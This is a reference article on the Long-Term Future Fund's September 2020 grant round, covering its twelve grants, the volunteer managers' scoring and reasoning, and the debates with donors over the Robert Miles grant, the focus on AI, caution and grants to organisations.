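# The Long-Term Future Fund's September 2020 grant round

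## The fund in 2020 and where the money went

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a charitable fund that pooled donations and granted them to projects aiming to improve the long-run future, especially by reducing catastrophic risks such as pandemics and dangerous AI. It belonged to the longtermist wing of effective altruism, a community whose members try to find out how money and careers can do the most good. Longtermists think improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. EA Funds collected the donations on its website and ran the LTFF alongside funds for animal welfare, global health and the effective altruism community's own infrastructure. In 2020 EA Funds was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that also handled the legal side of the grants.

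After each round of applications, the fund's managers published a payout report that listed the grants and explained why they made them. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020), the report on the summer 2020 round, covers twelve grants totaling $394,200. Ten had some connection with AI. The fund closed in August 2026. When EA Funds announced its successor, it counted more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. The September 2020 round makes up about 1% of that money.

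### Why the fund made small grants

The fund kept little money in reserve. Figures its managers gave in an online Q&A in December 2020 imply that donors had contributed about $1.2 million so far that year (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). The fund was spending about $1.5 million a year and had about $315,000 in hand. Donors ranged from small to large, and a single gift could change a round. The fund's April 2019 report describes an unexpected donation of about $715,000 that led the managers to reopen applications for two weeks (Long-Term Future Fund, 2019).

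With a budget of that size, the fund could not sustain large organisations. Oliver Habryka, one of the managers, said in the December session that supporting three of them at $500,000 a year would use up almost the whole budget. He also saw a gap in funding for smaller grants, since Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker in the same community, very rarely made grants below about $300,000. Private donors could have filled the gap, but many disliked giving to individuals and very new organisations, partly because those recipients often lacked charity status, so the gifts were not tax-deductible. CEA had set up a system to make such grants tax-deductible. The managers also knew enough people in the field to get references quickly on somebody without a track record, but Habryka thought that evaluating an organisation with a budget of $1 million a year would take more staff time than they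 had.

The managers differed in how much they favoured independent work. Adam Gleave thought that most people do better research inside an organisation, where they have structure and mentors. He still supported funding individuals because he thought AI safety organisations could grow by only 10–30% a year without neglecting their new staff, and grants could support talented people until there was room for them. He expected the share of grants to individuals to fall eventually. Other managers worried more about bad incentives in academia and were more willing to fund people to work outside it. Gleave also described the fund's approach as hits-based giving, which meant backing risky projects in the expectation that a few large successes would make up for many failures.

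The fund seems to have filled a real niche. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal (2023) called it one of the first grantmakers to make small grants to individuals, when few others did. Bergal was a fund manager and later the chair, so this is an insider's view, but the grant sizes are consistent with it. The median grant in the September round was about $28,000, and all twelve grants together came to less than one and a half times the smallest grant Open Philanthropy usually made.

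### How five volunteers decided

A committee of five unpaid fund managers, who also had other jobs, chose the grants. Matt Wage chaired it. In the previous round, he had written up the grants to two established organisations, 80,000 Hours and Rethink Priorities. Habryka worked on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Helen Toner had handled a grant in the previous round for research on competition law and AI, and another to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does mathematical research on AI alignment.

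Gleave and Bergal were new. Alex Zhu, a manager, had left early in 2020, and the committee wanted more people who could judge technical AI work. Wage appointed the two after a search and a trial round each, in March for Gleave and in July for Bergal. Gleave was a doctoral student under the computer scientist Stuart Russell at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. He had interned at DeepMind and, before that, had been a quantitative trader who gave away part of his earnings. Bergal was a researcher at AI Impacts, a small nonprofit that studies how and when advanced AI will arrive. She also wrote summaries of papers for the AI Alignment Newsletter and had looked into brain emulation, animal welfare and biosecurity for Open Philanthropy.

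Anyone could apply. One manager investigated each application, and the managers then scored it from −5 to +5, where zero meant no impact and a negative score meant harm. The fund approved an application if its average score was high enough. The threshold was 2.5 in December 2020, and the fund later gave its historical range as 2.0 to 2.5.

Averaging the scores allowed one manager to outweigh the other four, which could not happen in a majority vote. If one manager gave a project +5 and the other four gave it +2, which is below the threshold, the average was 2.6 and the project was funded, although four of the five would have turned it down. If four managers gave +4 and the fifth, sure the project would do damage, gave −5, the average was 2.2 and the project was rejected. The fund wanted a single enthusiastic manager to be able to get a project funded. Letting a strong objection block a grant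 suited it too, since Gleave said that the managers tried to be cautious wherever a grant might do serious harm.

Managers with a personal or work tie to an applicant recused themselves, withdrawing from both the discussion and the vote. There were two recusals in this round, Gleave from the grant to CHAI and Bergal from the grant to AI Impacts. These were the two largest grants, at $75,000 each, and together they made up 38% of the money.

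The committee's approval was formally a recommendation. CEA then ran its own due diligence, including a check that the grant fell within its charitable purposes, and required every grantee to report how they had spent the money. Grants could not fund political campaigns. The managers sometimes passed an application to a private donor instead, if the applicant agreed. They did not formally forecast what a grant would achieve. Habryka had tried forecasting in his own work and found that a useful set of predictions took five to ten hours to write, so the scores were the closest thing to a prediction that the fund recorded.

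### What donors thought

Earlier in 2020, EA Funds asked its donors how likely they were to recommend the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) to a friend or colleague, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average answer was 6.5, which the LTFF called a relatively low Net Promoter score. That score is normally the share of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the share who give low marks, so an average alone is hard to compare with other organisations' results. Some donors who were satisfied with the fund gave it a lower mark because their friends had no interest in longtermism. EA Funds planned to ask a more direct question next time.

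In their comments, some donors said they had not expected so many grants on AI risk. The website had until then suggested a default split of each donation across the funds, so a person could support the LTFF without having thought about it. EA Funds removed the default and made donors choose their funds. Other donors were disappointed that the fund did nothing on climate change. By December, EA Funds had added a separate climate fund to its site and edited the LTFF's page to make the LTFF's focus clearer.

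EA Funds was also writing a policy on conflicts of interest and planned stricter rules for grants to managers' personal acquaintances. Jonas Vollmer, who had just become head of EA Funds, said in the December session that donors had sometimes suspected a conflict in 2019 where none existed or where the managers had handled it properly. He also recalled one conflict that the fund may not have handled well.

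Some donors wanted more legible grants, meaning grants whose merit an outsider can judge from public information, such as a grant to a well-known institution. EA Funds considered creating a second fund for these donors, which would mainly support organisations that Open Philanthropy already backed. The LTFF planned to keep funding small projects and individuals. It promised to explain itself better by publishing a document on its process and holding a question-and-answer session, and it did both before the end of the year.

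### The twelve grants

The managers made eight of the grants, totaling $327,900, in the scheduled application round, or standard cycle. The other four, totaling $66,300, are off-cycle grants that they made between rounds from November 2019 to January 2020 and left out of earlier reports.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Cycle or date | Written up by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) | $75,000 | Hiring a research engineer for technical projects | Standard | Habryka |
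| AI Impacts | $75,000 | Research on the future of AI that can inform decisions | Standard | Gleave |
| Robert Miles | $60,000 | Videos on AI safety, and media support for AI safety organisations | Standard | Habryka |
| Center for Election Science | $50,000 | Promoting better voting methods in US elections | Standard | Wage |
| Gavin Taylor | $30,000 | Computational study of light pulses that might destroy viruses by vibration | Standard | Bergal |
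| Joe Collman | $25,000 | Algorithms and tests for AI safety via debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge | Standard | Gleave |
| Charlie Rogers-Smith | $7,900 | Alignment research and job applications | Standard | Wage |
| Alexis Carlier | $5,000 | Survey of experts on AI risk scenarios | Standard | Bergal |
| Alex Turner | $30,000 | Research on when and why AI designs seek power | January 2020 | Habryka |
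| Cambridge Summer Programme in Applied Reasoning (CaSPAR) | $26,300 | Summer camp for mathematically talented Cambridge students | January 2020 | Habryka |
| Gopal Sarma | $5,000 | Workshop on verified software, which comes with mathematical proof that it works as specified | January 2020 | Wage |
| Claudia Shi | $5,000 | Social event on "human-aligned AI" at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | November 2019 | Toner |

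In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report, the manager most excited about a grant usually wrote it up. If that was still the practice in 2020, the last column is probably a rough guide to which manager championed each grant. The four grants Habryka wrote up total $191,300, almost half of the money.

Although the fund preferred to support individuals, $200,000, or 51% of the round, went to three organisations, CHAI, AI Impacts and the Center for Election Science. The Center for Election Science's grant was unrestricted, meaning it could spend the money as it chose. CHAI had asked for money to hire an engineer, but Habryka judged that request mainly as if it were unrestricted too.

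### The balance between fields

The fund did not sort these grants by field, and the classification here is this reference's own. It uses four groups:

- **AI alignment research**, technical work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend: $137,900, or 35%, for CHAI, Turner, Collman and Rogers-Smith.
- **Field-building**, which brings people into a research field or connects those already in it: $96,300, or 24%, for Miles, CaSPAR, Shi and Sarma.
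- **AI forecasting and strategy**, research on when and how advanced AI will arrive and which risks matter most: $80,000, or 20%, for AI Impacts and Carlier.
- **Work outside AI**: $80,000, or 20%, for the Center for Election Science and Taylor.

Two grants could be classified differently, though neither change would alter the order of the groups. Rogers-Smith's grant paid for research, but it also gave him time to apply for doctoral programmes, so it could count as field-building. Alignment research would then drop to 33% and field-building would rise to 26%. Sarma's workshop is listed under field-building because it brought people together, but the managers funded it because a few AI safety researchers hoped that formal verification would help their work. Moving it to alignment research would put that group at 36% and field-building at 23%.

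Including or excluding CaSPAR changes the AI share more. The camp taught rationality and effective altruism in general, and only some of its students would ever work on AI. The three AI groups account for 80% of the money with CaSPAR included and 73% without it. Either way, the donors who noticed a tilt towards AI were right, and the argument over whether the fund had told them about it plainly enough continued into December.

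### Next to the other rounds of 2020

September's round was the smallest of the three that year. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) report has a headline total of $488,350, but the twelve grants it lists add up to $552,900, and the fund did not explain the difference there. In November the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) committed up to $355,000 to ten projects, plus up to $150,000 off-cycle for Richard Ngo to do a doctorate at Cambridge. Ngo's grant accounts for most of the difference between November and September, since the two rounds are about $27,000 apart on standard-cycle grants alone.

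The mix of recipients changed more than the totals did. April's grants to MIRI, 80,000 Hours and Rethink Priorities came to $268,200, about 49% of the listed sum, close to the 51% that went to organisations in September. In November, every grant went to an individual except one, which again went to CaSPAR. Applications had tripled since the summer, and the number the managers rated highly had doubled, which they attributed mainly to better advertising.

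The three reports together list 34 grants for 2020, excluding Shi's, which dates from 2019. Bergal later gave the same total, out of 211 applications, so the fund approved about one in six. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report put the fund's spending for all of 2020 at $1.4 million and announced 27 new grants worth $1,650,795. By then Wage had left and Bergal chaired the fund.

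## Why the managers made each grant

Habryka's write-ups in the Long-Term Future Fund's September report are the longest and the most open about doubts. He had explained in the fund's April 2019 report that he thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, so he tried to give his biggest hesitations and the reasons that had actually persuaded him. This can make his grants look weaker than his colleagues', but at least one grant with a short, confident write-up, the one for election reform, also raised doubts within the committee.

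### Habryka: $191,300

Robert Miles explains AI safety in videos on his own YouTube channel and on Computerphile, a channel about computer science. Habryka treated Miles's $60,000 grant mostly as a renewal, since the fund had given Miles $39,000 in April 2019. Videos on Miles's own channel averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the first grant, and by 2020 they usually passed 100,000. Habryka wrote that it would not surprise him if more than 15% of the people who had discovered AI alignment in the past year had done so through Miles's channel, though he was unsure how much engagement the views represented. View counts also don't measure how many viewers were new to the subject.

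Habryka cared about what viewers learned as well as how many there were. He liked that Miles presented alignment as a technical problem, kept it out of politics, and asked researchers which concepts needed better explanations. He also liked that Miles was trying to interest future researchers more than to get the largest possible audience. Gleave gave a similar reason in the fund's December 2020 Q&A. He said that most people had only come across AI risk in poor articles, and that Miles's videos were far better. He expected most of the benefit to come from the few viewers who went on to engage seriously.

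Habryka thought the main risk was that the videos would succeed in growing the alignment field at a bad time. He put at least a 5% probability on growth being harmful just then, because rapid growth could make the field harder to coordinate, make bad ideas popular, or bring in too many people without the background or talent to contribute much. He thought this unlikely, and he trusted Miles to change course if it turned out to be true. He did not discuss whether $60,000 was a fair price for the videos, which a reader soon questioned on the Effective Altruism Forum.

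Habryka was less sure about the $75,000 for CHAI. He thought a large part of CHAI's impact had come from Rohin Shah, who wrote the AI Alignment Newsletter and a long summary of the field's progress in 2018–2019. He saw most of Shah's contribution as field-building and distillation (explaining and summarising other people's research). Shah was about to leave, and Habryka did not see the rest of CHAI doing that work in the same way.

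His other doubt was about safety research that stays close to mainstream machine learning. Several authors had told him that during peer review they had to cut some of their papers' most important contributions to alignment, and often had to add material likely to confuse readers about a paper's purpose, such as simulations with predictable outcomes. If that is common, a publication record at good conferences is weak evidence of how much a group has helped with safety. Habryka based this on a handful of conversations and called his explanation very cursory. He believed that most of the other managers did not share his scepticism.

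Habryka still saw several reasons to make the grant. CHAI seemed to have made Shah more productive, so it might do the same for others. Habryka also valued the thinking of Andrew Critch, another researcher there, and hoped for more work from Stuart Russell. But he doubted that extra money would lead Russell to produce more, because managing a larger organisation takes time away from research. The specific request also made sense to him, because CHAI's experiments needed a lot of programming and its students reported that earlier research engineers had helped them do much better work. Habryka thought there was about a 20% chance that he would change his mind about how much good future grants like this one would do. He added that this applied less to the other managers who had supported the grant, so it was a poor guide to what the fund would do next.

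Alex Turner received $30,000 for tuition and living expenses during his doctorate at Oregon State University. It was his second grant of that size, and both supported work related to impact measures, which are formulas for how much an AI system changes the world around it. Designers can use them to discourage large side effects. In Turner's example, a machine built to make paperclips would make a few thousand and stop, instead of turning everything it could reach into paperclips. His own measure, attainable utility preservation, penalises a system for changing how well it could achieve other goals. Gaining power is one such change, which connects this work to his 2020 project on when and why AI designs seek power.

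In 2019 Habryka called impact measures very unlikely to lead to much concrete progress on the core problems of alignment, and said the grant was an endorsement of Turner's way of working, not his research direction. He wanted more people to work as Turner did. Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them publicly. He had also started on open problems long before he had covered all the background, written up his ideas clearly, and asked for criticism early.

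Habryka wrote that without the support of alignment researchers he trusted, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none, because he feared drawing attention away from better approaches. Some of the researchers he consulted shared his doubts, while others were excited. He sided with the second group because he had not spent enough time on the field to put much weight on his own view.

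By the time of the second grant, Habryka was less sceptical, though he still had doubts. He thought Turner understood the philosophical difficulties, and several people had told him that Turner's work had changed how they thought about alignment. He also praised Turner's series of posts explaining the ideas to other researchers. More generally, he argued that a promising approach many people doubt is worth more than one already known to be good, since somebody else will probably pursue the second anyway. This argument only works if the approach is promising, and Habryka was again relying partly on other people's judgment about that.

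CaSPAR, the Cambridge summer camp, received $26,300 for a week-long session and an alumni retreat. Habryka looked mainly at the staff, whom he considered competent, and at references from people who had worked with the team or attended in 2019, which seemed solid to him. He also compared CaSPAR to SPARC and ESPR, two older programmes with similar goals. Several people he thought highly of named SPARC as the main reason they had started working on the long-term future.

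The comparison also raised Habryka's main worry, which was that CaSPAR was shorter and much smaller than either programme. He thought the ideal size was about 30 participants, enough for people to form many connections while still trusting each other. CaSPAR had taken 12 students in 2019 and planned to take 16. The pandemic delayed the 2020 camp to 2021, so the fund had no new camp to assess when CaSPAR applied again. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) report that his assessment was mostly unchanged, apart from some further good references. The fund gave another $32,660, partly to enlarge the camp by admitting graduate students.

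### Gleave: $100,000

Gleave preferred research inside organisations, so he set a fairly high bar for funding people to work alone. Joe Collman, who was working on AI safety via debate, met it and received $25,000. Debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for different answers, each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes, and a human judge picks the winner. According to *Akbir Khan*, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's page about a later grant by the same grantmaking team, the advantage is that the judge only has to assess a few key points of disagreement, not each system's full reasoning. The method depends on true answers being easier to defend than false ones, which researchers have to test with real judges.

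Collman had begun collaborating with Beth Barnes at OpenAI, who was running debate experiments with human participants. He also planned to build simplified settings for training and testing debating systems. Gleave was persuaded because Collman had made progress on his own and had found established researchers to work with. He hoped the grant would let Collman produce work to show to employers or other funders.

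The fund had needed much less evidence for Collman's first grant. Habryka (2019) recommended $10,000 for him in November 2019, mostly because of referrals and testimonials. Collman was to learn about the field under David Krueger, an alignment researcher, and Habryka's confidence came largely from Krueger's reputation. The first grant was therefore a cheap test, and Gleave could use its results to judge the second grant.

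Some of the other managers were more enthusiastic than Gleave about independent researchers in general. In the fund's December session, Bergal said she was excited to fund them partly because organisations had so few openings that a rejection was weak evidence of a person's ability. Gleave agreed that jobs were scarce and said he often saw extremely talented people fail to get into doctoral programmes. But he preferred helping organisations grow faster to having a large share of the field work alone for years. He said he might change his mind if strong communities formed among independent researchers.

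Habryka's complaint about peer review and Gleave's preference for organisations partly conflict, because many of the organisations that could give a young researcher structure and mentors are universities. Gleave made the case for university labs in more detail in the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report. He estimated that students from a lab focused on safety would save six months to a year of reading and clarifying their ideas after graduation. Such labs could also recruit people with no connection to effective altruism. At the time he thought CHAI was the only academic lab with enough people working on technical safety. He was a student there, so he had seen the benefits himself but also had a reason to think well of it.

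Gleave supported AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI will develop, because it did work that universities reward too little. Much of its research summarised existing sources across several disciplines. Gleave described its topics as fairly obvious ones that, surprisingly, nobody else had looked into. Recent examples included interviews about why AI might turn out well by default and a study of sudden jumps in technological progress. He said the work had influenced his own views and that researchers he worked with often cited it. He mentioned no particular weakness and thought more money would continue to be useful.

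The grant's size, $75,000, followed from what Gleave called a "fair share" rule. When the fund supported an established organisation, it often tried to pay a share of the budget that matched its share of all the money available in the field. A fund that supplied a tenth of the money would pay about a tenth of the budget. This stops donors from waiting for each other to pay, and it pushes the organisation to find several donors so that it can survive losing one.

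Gleave said the grant was about a fifth of AI Impacts' budget, which implies a budget of about $375,000. AI Impacts spent about $300,000 in 2020, so the grant was closer to a quarter of its actual spending. He may have used a planned figure, and the difference is small. The rule doesn't clearly explain the choice of a fifth, because Open Philanthropy alone spent many times as much on AI risk as the LTFF did, and a strictly proportional share would have been much lower. The rule was probably a rough guide to splitting costs with the other likely donors to AI Impacts. In the spring of 2021, the LTFF tried a more exact method. It gave Krueger's new lab $200,000 and arranged with the Survival and Flourishing Fund that the first $120,000 of any grant that fund decided to give him would go to the LTFF instead.

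### Wage: $62,900

The Center for Election Science campaigns for approval voting in the United States. Under approval voting, people can vote for as many candidates as they like, and the candidate with the most votes wins. The usual American system, plurality voting, allows only one choice, so similar candidates can take votes from each other. Suppose 60% of voters like two similar candidates and divide evenly between them, while 40% back a third. Under plurality voting, the third candidate wins with 40%, against 30% for each of the others. Under approval voting, the 60% can vote for both candidates they like, and one of them wins.

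Wage wrote that voting theory experts widely consider approval voting a significant improvement, and that it tends to produce results closer to what voters want. He saw the $50,000 as a way to improve decisions within government. The organisation was young but had already won a ballot initiative in Fargo, North Dakota, a city of about 120,000 people. It was attempting the same in St. Louis, and then hoped to move on to larger cities and later states.

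Wage gave no reservations, but in December Gleave said there was "active debate" in the fund about how much to support general improvements to government, and used this grant as his example. The organisation could have used much more money, but the fund held back, mainly because it was unsure how much better voting would help the long-term future compared with work aimed directly at particular risks. This is a gap in Wage's argument, since a better way of electing city officials could be worth having and still do little about pandemics or AI. Still, when asked what he would do with a billion dollars, Gleave said he would feel reasonably good about giving the organisation $10–20 million.

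Charlie Rogers-Smith's $7,900 was a bridge grant. He was finishing a master's degree in statistics at Oxford and wanted to spend a year doing research with members of Yarin Gal's machine learning group there while he applied for PhDs. The managers thought Gal was better placed than they were to judge the proposal, and they understood that Gal's group could pay for it, but not immediately. They therefore gave Rogers-Smith enough to settle the plan with Gal or find another position, and the fund would lose very little if Gal turned him down.

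Wage's case for the $5,000 grant for Gopal Sarma's workshop was the thinnest in the round. The workshop, "Formal Methods for the Informal Engineer", was to take place at the Broad Institute, a research centre run with MIT and Harvard. Wage argued only that a few AI safety researchers had hopes for formal verification and that the workshop was a relatively cheap way to support progress. He did not explain how verification would apply to AI systems, and he had no results to report because the organisers had postponed the workshop when the pandemic began.

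### Bergal: $35,000

Alexis Carlier's $5,000 grant was mainly for a survey asking leading researchers in AI safety and governance which arguments had led them to work on existential risk from AI. Bergal thought these researchers strongly influenced what others in effective altruism believed and studied. But only a few of them had written their views down, often imprecisely, and those few might not be typical. She expected good questions and many responses because Carlier had already worked with prominent researchers on what the economics of delegation can teach about AI risk. By the time she wrote her explanation, she had taken the survey herself and thought it was good, though she didn't yet know whether enough people would answer.

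Gavin Taylor's $30,000 grant was further from her own field. He wanted to calculate whether pulses of light could destroy viruses by making them vibrate at their natural frequency, much as a note of the right pitch can shatter a glass. If everything went well, the study would identify viruses that were vulnerable in theory, and experiments, prototypes and commercial equipment could follow. The project appealed to her because the technique might be quick to adapt to a new virus in a future pandemic.

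Bergal wrote that she had largely deferred to colleagues in physics and biological risk, who convinced her that the approach was plausible and could make a meaningful difference in a future pandemic. She also got good feedback about Taylor's competence. Others had recently started similar work, which made his contribution less unusual. Her main uncertainty was how to compare a narrow project to combat viruses with everything else the fund could support, which the specialists could not resolve. She approved the grant but said she still had no good way of thinking about this question.

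### Toner: $5,000

Claudia Shi and Victor Veitch used their grant to hold a social event at NeurIPS in December 2019. About 100 people attended, and most of the money went on catering. Toner called such events an easy and very basic form of field-building, in which researchers interested in the long-term effects of AI could meet, compare ideas and perhaps start working together. The organisers returned $1,863, so the event cost the fund about $31 per person. One useful collaboration might have justified that cost, but Toner did not claim that any had followed.

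### How they judged

Track record seems to have mattered most for large grants. Three people in this round, Miles, Turner and Collman, had received grants before, and together they got $115,000, or 29% of the money. Gleave said the bar for renewals tended to be higher. Hits-based giving did not mean funding a project again when it was clearly not working, and the fund examined past work in detail before renewing a grant. Among the individuals without an earlier grant, only Taylor received more than $8,000.

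References mattered most when a manager could not assess the work alone. Bergal relied on specialists because she had no strong opinion about the physics. Habryka had an opinion about impact measures but let other researchers' views outweigh it. Wage deferred the most, leaving the decision on Rogers-Smith mostly to Gal. In the fund's December session, one manager said they were willing to fund any AI safety work that enough smart researchers would consider promising. This protects a fund from its managers' blind spots, but when researchers disagree, as they did about Turner, someone still has to decide whose judgment to trust.

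The managers trusted their own judgment more when they had used the work themselves. Gleave had learned from AI Impacts' research, Bergal had read Carlier's earlier work and taken his survey, and Habryka knew Miles's videos well. CHAI was an exception, because Habryka supported the grant even though he had read papers by its students and doubted much of their approach.

Habryka explained that grant partly because Gleave had recused himself, as Bergal had for AI Impacts, where she worked as a contractor. CEA already had conflict of interest rules for all its funds. Earlier in 2020 Habryka had circulated the *LTFF Conflict of Interest Policy*, a first draft of additional rules covering a wider range of conflicts. A drawback of the recusals was that the committee discussed each grant without the person who knew the organisation best. Even with the recusals, the other four members were still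 deciding whether to fund a colleague's workplace.

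## How donors and outside reviewers judged the round

Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum argued publicly about only one of the September 2020 grants, the $60,000 for Robert Miles. The criticism that followed in December was about the fund's overall record, and later reviewers mostly looked at other rounds.

### The dispute over Robert Miles

In the comments on the Long-Term Future Fund's September report, a user named So-Low Growth objected to Miles's $60,000 grant. Miles had released four or five videos in the past year and also had income from fans on Patreon. So-Low Growth asked whether the grant came with any requirements. The commenter thought that if the fund had offered the same money as a one-year job, it could have found many talented people who would have made far more videos.

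Vollmer, the head of EA Funds, replied that Miles had also made three videos for Computerphile in the past twelve months and recorded a podcast of the AI Alignment Newsletter. He doubted that a replacement would be easy to find, because he expected most YouTubers to distort important concepts. Another commenter pointed out that the fund chose among the applications it received, and that a better candidate might exist but hadn't applied.

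So-Low Growth still wasn't convinced, since seven videos seemed few and reading out a newsletter took little effort. Others counted viewers instead. One put Miles's total for the year at 500,000 views, or about 80,000 hours of watch time. The median YouTube video gets 89 views. If his numbers were the same the next year, $60,000 would come to 12 cents a view, or 75 cents for each hour watched. These figures slightly overstate the price of the videos, because the grant also paid for media support to AI safety organisations.

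One commenter argued that Miles's audience was the hardest thing to replace. The commenter guessed that a newcomer might need three to ten years to build one of that size, and that an established creator, who would risk losing viewers by changing subject, might want $300,000 to $1 million a year to do it. After looking at several leading YouTube explainers, the same commenter concluded that about ten main videos a year was normal. Another commenter replied that the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown had made about 100 since 2015, closer to 20 a year, and the first accepted the correction. Seven videos was therefore low, even allowing for the pandemic, which had probably slowed everyone down that year.

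The most useful reply was that the fund could not choose a more productive version of Miles, so it should fund him if he beat the next-best use of the money, unless he was crowding out a better project of the same kind. So-Low Growth ended the exchange "pretty convinced".

That argument is a good reason to fund Miles, but it doesn't settle how much to pay him. The fund could have offered less or asked for more videos, and nobody in the thread answered the original question about requirements. One manager explained in December that the fund generally paid for everything above its bar, without explicitly considering how much money it had. So the next-best use of the money was probably a project just below the bar or one in a later round, and outsiders couldn't see either.

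### AI and pandemics

Some donors had already told EA Funds in its survey that they were surprised by how much went to AI. In the Long-Term Future Fund's December question-and-answer session, a commenter quickly classified every grant the fund had made. By that count, AI had received more than half of the money and about 19 times as much as pandemics, which had received $114,000 in five grants. Rationality training had received over four times as much as pandemics. Open Philanthropy, by comparison, had spent about $1.50 on AI for every dollar on biosecurity.

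The September round was less lopsided than that. Its AI grants, including CaSPAR, totaled about ten times the $30,000 that went to Gavin Taylor's antiviral study, the only pandemic grant.

The commenter objected mainly to how the fund described itself. The first sentence of its web page named AI and pandemics as the risks it especially addressed, but a statement that grants had so far prioritised AI came about 1,500 words later. The commenter also asked who had decided to concentrate on AI, and why almost all the managers had a background in it.

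Vollmer answered that the fund received few applications about pandemics. He said the page also had to attract applicants, and mentioning pandemics less might bring in even fewer. Gleave, however, said elsewhere in the session that the fund had received a reasonable number of biosecurity applications in recent rounds, though far fewer than for AI, and had accepted relatively few. Many proposed to raise awareness in general, which he thought required more care and experience than the applicants showed. He was about equally excited by extra work on AI and on biosecurity, largely because biosecurity was more neglected.

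It matters which account is closer to the truth, because advertising can fix a shortage of applications but does less if the applications are weak or the managers are badly placed to recognise good ones. Bergal had largely deferred to specialists on Taylor's grant, which gives some support to the worry about expertise. The commenter doubted that applications would ever bring in much good biosecurity work, because few people in effective altruism worked on it and the large institutions in the field were unlikely to apply to the LTFF.

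Vollmer agreed with many of these points and said improvements were coming. The fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, has since removed the ambiguity. At its launch, EA Funds said the new fund would, for now, support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI.

### Whether the fund had become too cautious

Another commenter in the December session worried that the grants looked too reasonable. This person had read the April, September and November 2020 reports, found no grant that looked "obviously dumb", and was moderately confident in disagreeing with only one. That could mean the managers and the commenter had good judgment, or simply similar tastes. It could also mean the managers were picking grants that would look good to donors at first glance. Choosing grants that way would defeat part of the fund's purpose, which was to support risky projects that donors could not judge for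 themselves.

The commenter cited the April 2019 round as evidence. It had drawn heavy criticism, but the commenter now thought well of quite a few grants that had looked suspicious at the time. Elsewhere in the session, Vollmer said that some of that round's grants had not been good, but he declined to name them because doing so publicly might hurt the recipients.

Gleave defended choosing grants that outsiders can understand. He thought accountability usually makes organisations work better, and that donors give less when they cannot follow a fund's reasoning. A fund might therefore gain more from raising extra money than it loses by passing over a few good grants that are hard to explain. He said he would vote much the same way if the money were his own, though he was much stricter about conflicts of interest when handling the fund's money. He also described his taste as more conservative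 than that of some other longtermists.

Habryka disagreed. He said pressure towards lower-risk grants had "reduced the expected value of the fund by a lot" and was one reason he had become less involved. He considered Alex Zhu's departure from the committee a great loss in this respect. A third reply, apparently from Vollmer, said the fund might be slightly too risk-averse and could perhaps lower its threshold for approving grants.

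The September round gives Habryka's complaint some support, since about half of the money went to three organisations that donors could look up. Habryka himself wrote up the grant to one of them, CHAI. But excessive caution would show mainly in the applications that the managers rejected, which the fund did not publish.

### The share that went to organisations

Also in December 2020, an annual review of AI safety research for donors included a short assessment of the LTFF. The reviewer, a donor to the fund who had worked in institutional investment, thought most of the year's grants were at least plausibly valuable, many were quite good, and none were "totally egregious". The reviewer estimated that about two thirds of the money had gone to AI and thought many of the other grants were sensible too. The only grant the reviewer questioned, which helped a therapist move to the San Francisco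 Bay Area, was not part of the September round. The review gives an informed reader's general impression and does not discuss individual grants in detail.

The reviewer's main complaint was that the fund gave too much to major organisations. The September report had promised a continued focus on small projects and individuals, but the reviewer found that over a third of the year's money had gone to major organisations, and that the amount seemed to have grown since 2019. The reviewer argued that donors could assess those organisations themselves and gave to the LTFF to reach small projects, so they would probably see the grants to organisations as a mild "tax" whenever the fund chose different ones from those they would have picked.

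CHAI, AI Impacts and the Center for Election Science received 51% of the money in the September round, which makes it look worse on this measure than the year as a whole. But AI Impacts was hardly a large organisation, and without it the share falls to 32%.

The reviewer cared about whether donors could judge a recipient without the fund's help, so size may also be the wrong test. Readers of the same review could judge CHAI and AI Impacts, because each had its own section. Those two grants made up 38% of the round, which makes the complaint fair by this test.

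It is unclear how much donors lost by the fund's grant to CHAI. The reviewer shared Habryka's concern about Rohin Shah's departure but still planned to donate a significant amount to CHAI, so the fund had chosen an organisation that this donor would have picked anyway. One reader of the review wrote that they would not mind if an established organisation was the best use of their money, as long as a meaningful part went to projects they would never have heard of. The reviewer also decided to give to the LTFF again, because they knew of no other practical way for small donors to support small projects.

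The fund had also paid all twelve grants by the time it published the promise. Its November round, which went almost entirely to individuals, is therefore a better test of whether it kept that promise.

### Sempere's study of earlier grants

None of these critics could yet say much about the grants' results. Nuño Sempere tried to find out what earlier recipients had done with their money in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (June 2021), and was surprised that nobody had already done so. The study covers the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds, not the September 2020 round.

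Sempere reviewed 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out five worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest. For each grant he reviewed, he briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, usually without contacting the grantee. He then judged whether the grant had achieved its stated purpose or something similarly valuable.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
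|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. The true figure could be as high as 74%, since there was too little information to judge six of the others. When Sempere followed up on some grantees with little online presence, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

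He found the success rate disappointing at first, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader instead thought that so many successes showed the fund was taking too little risk. The table doesn't show who was right, because hits-based giving depends on how large the biggest successes are, and the table puts a grant that slightly beat expectations in the same category as one that transformed a field.

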